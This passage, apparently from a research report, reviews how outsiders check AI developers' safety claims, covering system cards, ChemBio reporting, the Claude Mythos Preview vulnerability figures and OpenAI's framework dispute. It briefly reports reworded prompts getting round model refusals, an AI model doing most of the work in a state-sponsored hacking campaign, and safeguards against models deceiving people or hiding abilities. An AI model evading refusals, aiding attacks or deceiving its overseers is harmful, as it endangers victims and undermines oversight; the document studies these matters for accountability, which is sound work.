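| Significant risk | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| No qualifying response | 154 | Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response by the company |

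The last group is 86% of the 179 findings. A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 findings had such a response.

The method misses any fix that a company kept to itself. A developer that learns how to defeat one of its safeguards may repair it quietly, perhaps to avoid advertising the weakness. It may also announce the repair without crediting the evaluator, or fix the problem before the evaluator publishes. The method also doesn't seem to count changes to a company's reasoning, because they aren't mitigations. For example, Anthropic corrected many of the problems that METR found in its sabotage report in 2025. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from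 the summer of 2026 before the study came out in November.

A looser definition of a response would lower the 86% by about 10 percentage points for every 18 findings it moved out of the "no response" group. If the researchers had also accepted fixes that companies announced without attribution, and a third of the 154 findings in that group had one, the figure would fall to about 58%. It would fall below half only if at least 65 of the 154 counted as having a response.

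But looser definitions have their own errors. Companies change their models often, so a safeguard that appears after an adverse finding may be unrelated to it. If a general statement that the company takes the problem seriously counted as a response, the figure could fall a long way without any model becoming safer. The 86% is best read as the share of serious findings for which outsiders cannot see a proper response. The share that companies ignored is probably lower, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

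Other methods could narrow the uncertainty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose and manage AI risks, also relied on public documents and probably underestimated what companies do. It suggests surveying or interviewing them, and collecting incident reports and enforcement actions as independent evidence. Evaluators could also rerun the original test on a model's current version. That would detect an unannounced fix but not show whether the evaluator's finding prompted it.

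Governments seldom made up for the lack of visible responses. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to penalise the worst plants. Most adverse findings about AI have no comparable consequence, so more checking might not bring the same improvement.

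Later checks are also harder when a company doesn't publish what it fixed and how, because the next evaluator has no claim about the fix to test and has to rediscover whether the problem exists.

### Whether disclosure and checking go together

Across subjects, more disclosure went with more outside evaluation in the 2025 study of social impacts. Developers and outsiders both reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and both almost ignored the treatment of data workers. If disclosure mostly replaced outside checks, outsiders might instead be expected to concentrate on subjects that developers neglect.

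This is weak support for the idea that disclosure triggers checks, because developers and academics might have chosen the same subject for their own reasons. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets attention because people know more about it and can measure it more easily. Such content also threatens companies' reputations.

Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. American models received the most outside evaluation, followed by Chinese ones, and the researchers think popularity is the main explanation. IBM was the most transparent company in the 2025 index, with 95 points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36. If outsiders test ChatGPT more often than IBM's models, transparency could appear to discourage outside testing when testers were just choosing the more popular model.

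Disclosure does not always stop outside testing, since evaluators have produced hundreds of reports on models whose developers publish a great deal. But disclosure is not enough to produce thorough checking, since most of the evaluations in system cards are internal. These data don't show how many checks would have taken place if developers had published less.

### A panel study that could separate cause from coincidence

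A panel study, which follows the same subjects over time, could get closer to an answer. Researchers might track ten developers across eight kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage by the model itself. Every quarter they would record what each developer had published about each risk and which outside checks had begun since. Using a fixed list of risks would show where a developer had published nothing. The researchers would have to search for outside checks separately, because developers' own documents leave out many of them. For each check, they would record how much access and time it involved.

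They could then estimate an equation such as:

checks = β × disclosure in the previous quarter + developer-and-quarter effect + developer-and-risk effect + risk-and-quarter effect + error

The first effect controls for anything that attracts testers to all of a developer's work in a given quarter, such as its popularity or the release of a powerful model. The second controls for lasting interest in a particular developer's record on a particular risk, and the third for periods when every evaluator is worried about the same risk, such as cyberattacks. With these controls, β measures how checks of one risk changed after the developer disclosed more about that risk in particular. A positive β would suggest that disclosure triggers checks, and a negative one that it replaces them.

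An invented example shows how this works and how it could go wrong. A developer publishes a detailed claim about cyberattacks but nothing new about biological weapons:

| Risk | Checks in the quarter before | Checks in the quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (new claim) | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Biological weapons (nothing new) | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The difference between the changes suggests that the claim attracted two extra checks. But some testers might have switched from one subject to the other, as in a field experiment. Researchers would therefore also need to compare total checks across companies, although popularity is harder to rule out as an explanation in that comparison.

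Timing could also mislead researchers. A developer that knows evaluators are already interested in a risk may publish more about it in advance. If outside checks were already increasing before the disclosure, the disclosure probably was not the main cause. A change in disclosure that developers did not choose would provide more convincing evidence. When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, some developers may have had to publish much more than before, while others were already publishing most of what it requires. Researchers could compare how outside checks changed for the two groups, provided the law did not also make evaluators more interested in one group than the other.

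Ten developers, eight risks and three years of quarterly records would produce 960 observations, but only ten companies would be making the disclosure decisions. The estimate could therefore still be quite uncertain, and one unusual company could change it. Researchers could already run a smaller version, because Reuel and colleagues (2025) released their data. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and researchers could test whether outside evaluations of that impact then rose or fell relative to evaluations of other subjects.

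## Studies of how specific safety claims are

Outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer has said what it measured and how, so specific claims might be expected to attract more checks than vague ones. No study appears to have compared how often outsiders check each kind of claim about AI. Researchers have measured how testable and how detailed developers' claims are. Most of the evidence on how readers respond to specific claims comes from companies' annual reports.

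### Rewriting a vague claim

Developers' safety claims can be vague. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that Meta published only one sentence about its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its users.

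The table makes the invented claim more precise one detail at a time. The task is a harmless substitute for making a weapon, which no ethical trial could ask people to do.

| Detail added | Wording | What an outsider could now test |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model does not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons | Very little, because the developer can dismiss any help as not "meaningful" |
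| Population | Novices are adults with no laboratory training | Whether the people in the developer's trial fit that description |
| Task | They try to complete a set laboratory procedure on a harmless microbe within a week | Whether people using the model succeed, and whether experts consider the procedure a fair stand-in |
| Baseline | Similar adults attempt it with internet search but no AI model | How much the model adds to what people could find anyway |
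| Threshold | The model raises the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points | Whether the difference exceeds the limit, and whether the limit is too generous |
| Refuting result | The developer will withdraw the claim if a trial's 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 10 points | Whether the claim fails on terms that the developer accepted in advance |

The last two details also let readers judge whether a trial was large enough. Suppose 20% of the search-only group succeed and 24% of the group with the model do. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 12 points. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, but the trial would not rule out uplift above the limit. With 400 people in each group, the same success rates would give an interval of about −2 to 9.7 points, which narrowly supports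 the claim.

A precise claim can be true even when the broader claim it replaces is false. For example, a model might help novices very little with one procedure but a lot with another, or it might mainly help people who already have some training. An outsider who confirmed the precise claim would have verified less than many readers assume. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a broad claim that a system is "acceptably safe" as a placeholder for more specific subclaims. A developer could follow this approach by publishing the broad claim with several narrow ones and an argument that connects them. Outsiders could then test the narrow claims and criticise the argument.

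The same work describes comparative claims, for example that a model is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant benchmarks. Outsiders can check these fairly easily if both versions are available. But the comparison gives little assurance that the new model is safe if nobody established how safe the previous version was.

### Which published claims outsiders can test

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) classifies what companies write about AI risks in their annual reports and rates how vague the statements are. A statement counts as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. A statement that names a particular risk but not what the company is doing about it gets a middle rating.

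Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about developers' own documents in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. They found 56 safety claims about mental health, violent content and bias in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By prompting the models, outsiders could gather evidence for or against 29 of the claims, including 20 of the 31 for Claude and 9 of the 25 for GPT-5.5.

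Of the 27 claims that outsiders could not test this way, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders could not reproduce. Another six concerned one component of the system in isolation. Only three were untestable because no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict them. Lack of access seems to have been a bigger obstacle than vague wording, but the method probably understates vagueness because the researchers looked for access problems first and counted a claim that was both vague and internal as internal.

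The researchers then tested nine claims for which refusal was the right behaviour to measure. Both models refused more than 95% of the standard benchmark prompts, but varying the wording produced responses that contradicted six of the nine claims. Automated graders flagged 312 apparent failures, of which human reviewers confirmed 19. An outsider who relied on the automated graders would have reported about 16 times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed, so even a testable claim can take a lot of work to test well.

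Reviewers also had trouble agreeing on what would refute a claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 on whether claims were testable but only 0.46 on whether complying with a harmful request would count against a claim. In one case, Anthropic was describing its results on a particular bias benchmark when it wrote that Claude did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues counted a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that its sentence was only about the benchmark. There would be less room for dispute if Anthropic had stated the scope of the claim and the result that would refute it.

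Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that safety claims become harder to reproduce as the stakes rise. Outsiders can often rerun a general capability benchmark, but they usually get only a prose summary of tests for weapons-related uplift, and almost nothing that would let them trace how a developer reached its overall conclusion about risk. This ranking reflects the researchers' judgement rather than a count of published claims, though it fits the pattern in the two system cards.

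Some of the missing details would be dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers submitting conference papers show such evidence to reviewers in confidence. If even that is impossible, the researchers could still describe the work but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This rule would tie the strength of a claim to how well others can check it. Some claims could not be verified even with confidential access to a model's answers. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) reviewed 21 governance instruments, including laws, and gave its worst rating where verification would need a kind of access not yet in use.

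### What three model reports left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It builds on an earlier checklist, which was revised after expert review. A report scores a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The criteria cover much the same details as the rewritten claim, such as the threat a test relates to, the human baseline and what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

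Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good reporting, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reports they chose were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so most others at the time would probably have scored lower.

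No company stated concretely in its report what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how mixed results would add up to a higher level of risk. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that the company could still publish in advance a set of results that would indicate higher risk, and revise the set if it learned something new.

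Without such conditions, readers cannot check the step from the results to the conclusion. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. On three of its four written biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI did not explain why these results meant that the model could not yet give novices meaningful help. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

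The companies' conclusions could still have been right. Written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, so a model that outscores experts on them may be of limited help in practice. But if high scores do not indicate danger, companies need other evidence to show that their models are safe, and the reports gave outsiders little of it to examine.

Results also depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. On the same set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one Claude model, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Even a precise score means little unless the developer also describes the elicitation.

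Outsiders exposed a problem of this kind in Meta's cybersecurity tests. Meta had concluded from low scores that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Other researchers reran the tests with basic techniques, such as letting the models reason step by step and use tools, and raised the score on one test from 5% to 100%. If Meta had not published the tests and had written only that its models posed little cyber risk, the researchers could not have shown so clearly where the argument failed. Meta kept its original method in the next edition of the tests but listed the missing techniques as a limitation.

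A retest of o3 also depended on a named test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format than SecureBio, the test's designer, recommended. When SecureBio ran the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, so readers could see why the results differed. But SecureBio might well have tested o3 without OpenAI's report, so the retest is weak evidence that the disclosure prompted the check.

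Like system cards, reports by outside evaluators can leave out details that readers need to judge how far to trust them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained the context of the work. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for matters such as how they were chosen and paid. The three reports by METR, an outside evaluator, had overall averages between 0.78 and 0.89, close to the 0.86 for the whole sample.

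### Results before and after safeguards

The rewritten claim about novices still has a gap, because it does not say whether they used the model with its safeguards switched on. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both results, since the same score can call for different decisions:

| | The released model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The released model often complies |
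|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards find no dangerous abilities | Probably safe to release, even for download | Possibly safe for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Tests without safeguards find dangerous abilities | Possibly safe as an online service with restrictions, but not for download | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

Readers need results on a model's abilities to know which row applies, and results on its refusals to know which column applies. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' practices in early 2025, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused, and had not reported results with safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no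 safety evaluation. Some of these practices have probably changed since.

Outside evaluators at the time mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because developers offered them nothing else. An outsider with ordinary access can see that a model refuses a request but often cannot tell whether it is capable of doing what was asked. Adding "without safeguards" to a claim therefore makes it more informative but also harder to check unless the developer cooperates. All nine claims that Moshood and colleagues tested for refusals were about models as released.

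### Vague commitments in safety frameworks

Outsiders can check the promises in a safety framework only if they can tell what would count as breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

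The overall score measures completeness more than precision. For example, a company loses points for having no internal auditor, however clearly it writes. Some of the individual results relate more directly to precision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The researchers also marked down wording such as "may consider", which companies often used about major steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without ever pausing. Vague wording can also lead to disputes between a developer and its critics over whether the developer kept a commitment, as later happened with OpenAI's framework.

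All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. These scores do not show that any company suppressed findings. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, so their grades, like the scores for the White House commitments, may not reflect what the companies do. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders have ranked some of the companies differently, partly because they considered more than the frameworks.

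### How precision could affect checking

The simplest reason to expect outsiders to check specific claims more often is that these claims are easier to check. A developer that names a public benchmark, the model version and the elicitation method saves an outsider a lot of work. In the earlier example of the insurer, a specific claim led to a check only when it made the test easy enough to repeat.

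Financial analysts seem to make better use of specific information. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) studied the section of US annual reports in which companies must describe their main risks. It measured specificity as the share of words that were names, dates, places, percentages or sums of money. Share prices moved more when companies filed more specific reports. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company, judged risk reliably only for companies with more specific disclosures.

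Hope and colleagues tested whether other features of these companies explained the price movements by applying each company's 2006 specificity score to its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory. They found no effect, which makes that explanation less likely. But their measure is a poor guide to whether a claim is testable. A safety report full of dates and benchmark names would score well even if no result could contradict its conclusion. The study also measured how readers used the disclosures, not whether anyone verified them.

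Specific claims can also bring larger penalties when they turn out to be false. US courts generally treat vague praise, such as calling a company's safeguards world-class, as puffery that no reasonable person would rely on, so it is rarely grounds for a lawsuit. A false claim that the company ran 400 trials when it ran 40 can be grounds for one, although a plaintiff would usually also have to show that the error mattered. Critics and lawyers therefore have more to gain from checking the number of trials than the praise. It is unknown how often this leads anyone to check an AI developer's claim.

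If developers face consequences for specific claims that prove false, those that doubt their own results will tend to avoid making such claims, so precision becomes a sign of confidence. Some evidence of this comes from climate reporting. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, used a language model to detect cheap talk, such as vague commitments, in companies' climate disclosures. Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and greater risks to their reputation, according to a summary of the paper. A reader with time to check only a few companies might sensibly start with those that make vague disclosures.

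Precision therefore makes a claim easier to check but also makes the check less likely to find a problem, the same trade-off that the insurer faced. Developers that expect to pass a check will make specific claims more often, so specific claims should pass more often even if precision doesn't make developers more careful. A researcher who compared the failure rates of specific and vague claims could easily mistake this selection for an effect of precise wording.

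Scrutiny can also make claims more precise. In an earlier version of the climate study, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) examined 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. They found that initiatives engaging directly with companies reduced cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure frameworks remained prone to it. The same may be true of AI developers. Anthropic, for example, added detail at METR's suggestion in 2025. Precise claims may therefore follow outside checks instead of prompting them.

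Detail may also reassure people who never intend to check. A legislator who sees confidence intervals and named benchmarks in a system card may assume that specialists have reviewed them, and cannot easily find out whether they have. The experiment with paid checks proposed earlier could measure this effect.

Fear of liability can push companies back towards vague claims. In the United States, companies that make forecasts get some protection from lawsuits if they include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) note in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that the compulsory risk section may count as such a warning. Under official guidance, boilerplate is not enough, but *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) found that judges were less likely to rule warnings inadequate when they were longer and less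 specific. A general warning covers more possible problems, and the most common reason judges rejected warnings was that the company had left out an important risk. The securities regulator was also less likely to question warnings that resembled those of other companies in the same industry.

Hope and colleagues also found that companies were less specific when details could help their competitors. AI developers have both reasons to be vague. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to write one that is hard to violate. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The timing does not establish why xAI removed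 the thresholds, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to them.

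## Cases in which outsiders checked published claims uninvited

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders tested several well-known claims by AI developers without the developers' cooperation. They used the evidence available to them, such as a developer's detailed descriptions of software flaws, public records of repairs, or the wording of a company's own policy. When a developer published a striking claim but little that could be tested, outsiders mostly criticised the claim.

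### Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. It offered the model to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic claimed the model had already found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser.

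*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence. Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The post also explained a few flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding these details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

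In place of the missing details, Anthropic published hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing a single letter of the document changes the code. When Anthropic releases its report on a flaw, anyone can compare the report's hash with the one from April. A match proves that the company had the report in April and has not altered it since, but not that the flaw is serious or that an AI found it. Until the company releases the report, outsiders learn almost nothing from the hash.

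### Tests of the flaws that Anthropic described

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, published a test within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the sections of code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

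AISLE had no access to Mythos Preview, and Fort acknowledged that its test skipped the work of finding the suspicious code among thousands of files. The results therefore do not contradict Anthropic's claim that its model found the flaws, but they weaken the impression that only a restricted model could have understood them.

A reader, Chase Brower, then checked AISLE's work by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the original code and the repaired code. All six found the flaw every time, but only one recognised the repair every time. A model that calls all code unsafe will never miss a flaw, so the first result was less impressive than it looked. Fort added the new results to the original post.

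AISLE later tried to fill the gap in its first test with a tool that scans whole codebases, described in *System Over Model*. The tool found the FreeBSD flaw using a very small model. AISLE released the tool, so others can repeat the work. In August, another researcher reported on the blog of APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, that commercial models could replicate such findings with the right workflow.

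The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, checked vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in their code. The check was only partly uninvited, because Anthropic had offered access to open-source projects. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that the promised access never came, and that someone else eventually ran the model and sent a report. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity.

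Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". However, earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so few easy flaws remained. Stenberg also cautioned that curl is a single codebase and that the model might do much better on others.

### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

By June there was enough public evidence for a broader assessment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two abilities that the announcement had combined.

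For exploitation, Epoch combined results from about fifteen benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that some sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally capable had been looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

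The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because no suitable benchmark existed. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the increase might have come from much harder searching. Epoch judged that the model's practical advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

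Epoch relied on scores from people who had run Mythos Preview, including staff at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), rather than running the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, but Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The uninvited review thus got some of its best data from evaluators with access. Epoch's paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is a possible conflict of interest, but the review's main finding favoured Anthropic, their competitor.

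### VulnCheck's count of repairs

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked a different part of the claim. Its researcher Patrick Garrity wanted to know how many of the thousands of flaws appeared in public records. In April, VulnCheck searched the CVE database, the standard public list of software flaws, and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but only one that named Project Glasswing. It suggested that Anthropic publish its discoveries in one place.

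On 22 May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard and a ledger of individual flaws. By then it had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). VulnCheck's suggestion may not have influenced the launch, since Anthropic had already promised in April to eventually publish details of each flaw.

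The ledger gave VulnCheck much more to check. In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger showed 27 repairs, although Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger, and ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline for publishing details. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed the flaw.

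In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and software maintainers had rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that expert contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude for 89% of 198 flaws. Both findings could be accurate, since a maintainer may know that attackers can't reach the faulty code, or may play down a flaw in their own software. But a reader who had seen only the April figure would probably have expected the maintainers to agree with Claude more often.

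The fullest count came in November. These are Anthropic's own figures for 2 November, from its dashboard and ledger:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

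VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasised the last figure, which had risen by only 15 since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the figure and got no response from Anthropic before publication. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard and pointed out the dashboard's larger figure of 629. That count had been 421 in September, so on that measure maintainers had patched 208 more flaws in two months, and repairs had not stalled as VulnCheck's figure suggested.

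The repair rate also depends on which total is used. The 217 findings marked as fixed are 0.6% of all possible flaws, while the 629 patched are 12% of those reported. The second percentage is a fairer measure of the maintainers' progress, since most could not fix a flaw that nobody had reported to them. Neither percentage includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own software, because the ledger covers only open-source projects.

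VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% because the ledger listed about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic (2026) explains that the rate is the share of reviewed findings that security firms confirmed as real, including any that someone else had already reported, so duplicates do not lower it. However, the firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and the rate may not hold for the rest.

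Curl's maintainers provided a small independent test the same month, after the project joined a scanning service that Anthropic had launched in October. Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities and rated 44 of them as low severity. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. They therefore agreed that there was a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases. The 11% accepted as vulnerabilities is not directly comparable with 94.2%, because curl is unusually well tested and its maintainers had recently raised their bar for calling something a vulnerability.

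Anthropic changed some of its practices over these months. It now describes its true positive rate as only "one proxy for impact" and the number of patches as a more reliable one. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. Anthropic does not appear to have credited VulnCheck with any of these changes, so they would not count as responses to its findings under the strict definition in the Belfer Center's study.

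### The espionage report

In November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

Anthropic described the stages of the campaign but did not name the victims. It also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code. Security teams routinely share these traces so that others can search their own networks. With them, outsiders could have looked for the same attackers and perhaps confirmed who they were. They still could not have tested the estimate of 80–90%, because the evidence for it was in Anthropic's records of how the attackers had used Claude.

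Several security researchers criticised the report for these omissions, and some doubted that attackers could have achieved so much with an AI model when ordinary users found such models unreliable. None of them could show that the claim was false, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the victims or an investigation. Anthropic did correct its original statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second. A committee of the US House of Representatives then asked the company's chief executive to testify about the campaign, which suggests that legislators took the claim seriously without an independent check.

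### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, checked whether OpenAI had followed its own policy. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High but had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

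Within a week, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's new disclosure law. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

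OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI did not consider GPT-5.3-Codex autonomous enough to need them. According to Fortune (2026), the two sides disagreed about the meaning of the phrase "in conjunction with". OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

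The Midas Project made its allegation without special access by comparing two public documents, but it could not inspect OpenAI's internal safeguards or determine how autonomously the model could work. OpenAI published its reading of the rule only alongside the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so outsiders had no earlier statement to hold it to.

The allegation appears to have led to no official ruling. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) suggested that the case could become the law's first test. Without a ruling, other developers still don't know how a court would treat an ambiguous framework.

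Critics continued to use the framework to ask specific questions. In July 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical, the highest level. At that level, the framework requires further safeguards before development continues. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it planned to add the safeguards. Outsiders could not test the model, so they could only compare what they knew about it with the published definition.

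### Models released without reports

If readers take silence as bad news, a missing report might also prompt outside checks. Three releases in 2025 suggest that people mostly respond by demanding the report, and sometimes by running small tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and described the release as experimental. Journalists and policy researchers asked where the card was, and Google published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety pledge. It is unclear whether the delay led anyone to run a test they would not have run otherwise. Reed and colleagues later compared Gemini's biology scores with those of human experts, but they could do so only because Google had by then published the scores.

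xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised their competitor for this. An anonymous user tested the model and wrote that it had no meaningful safeguards. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

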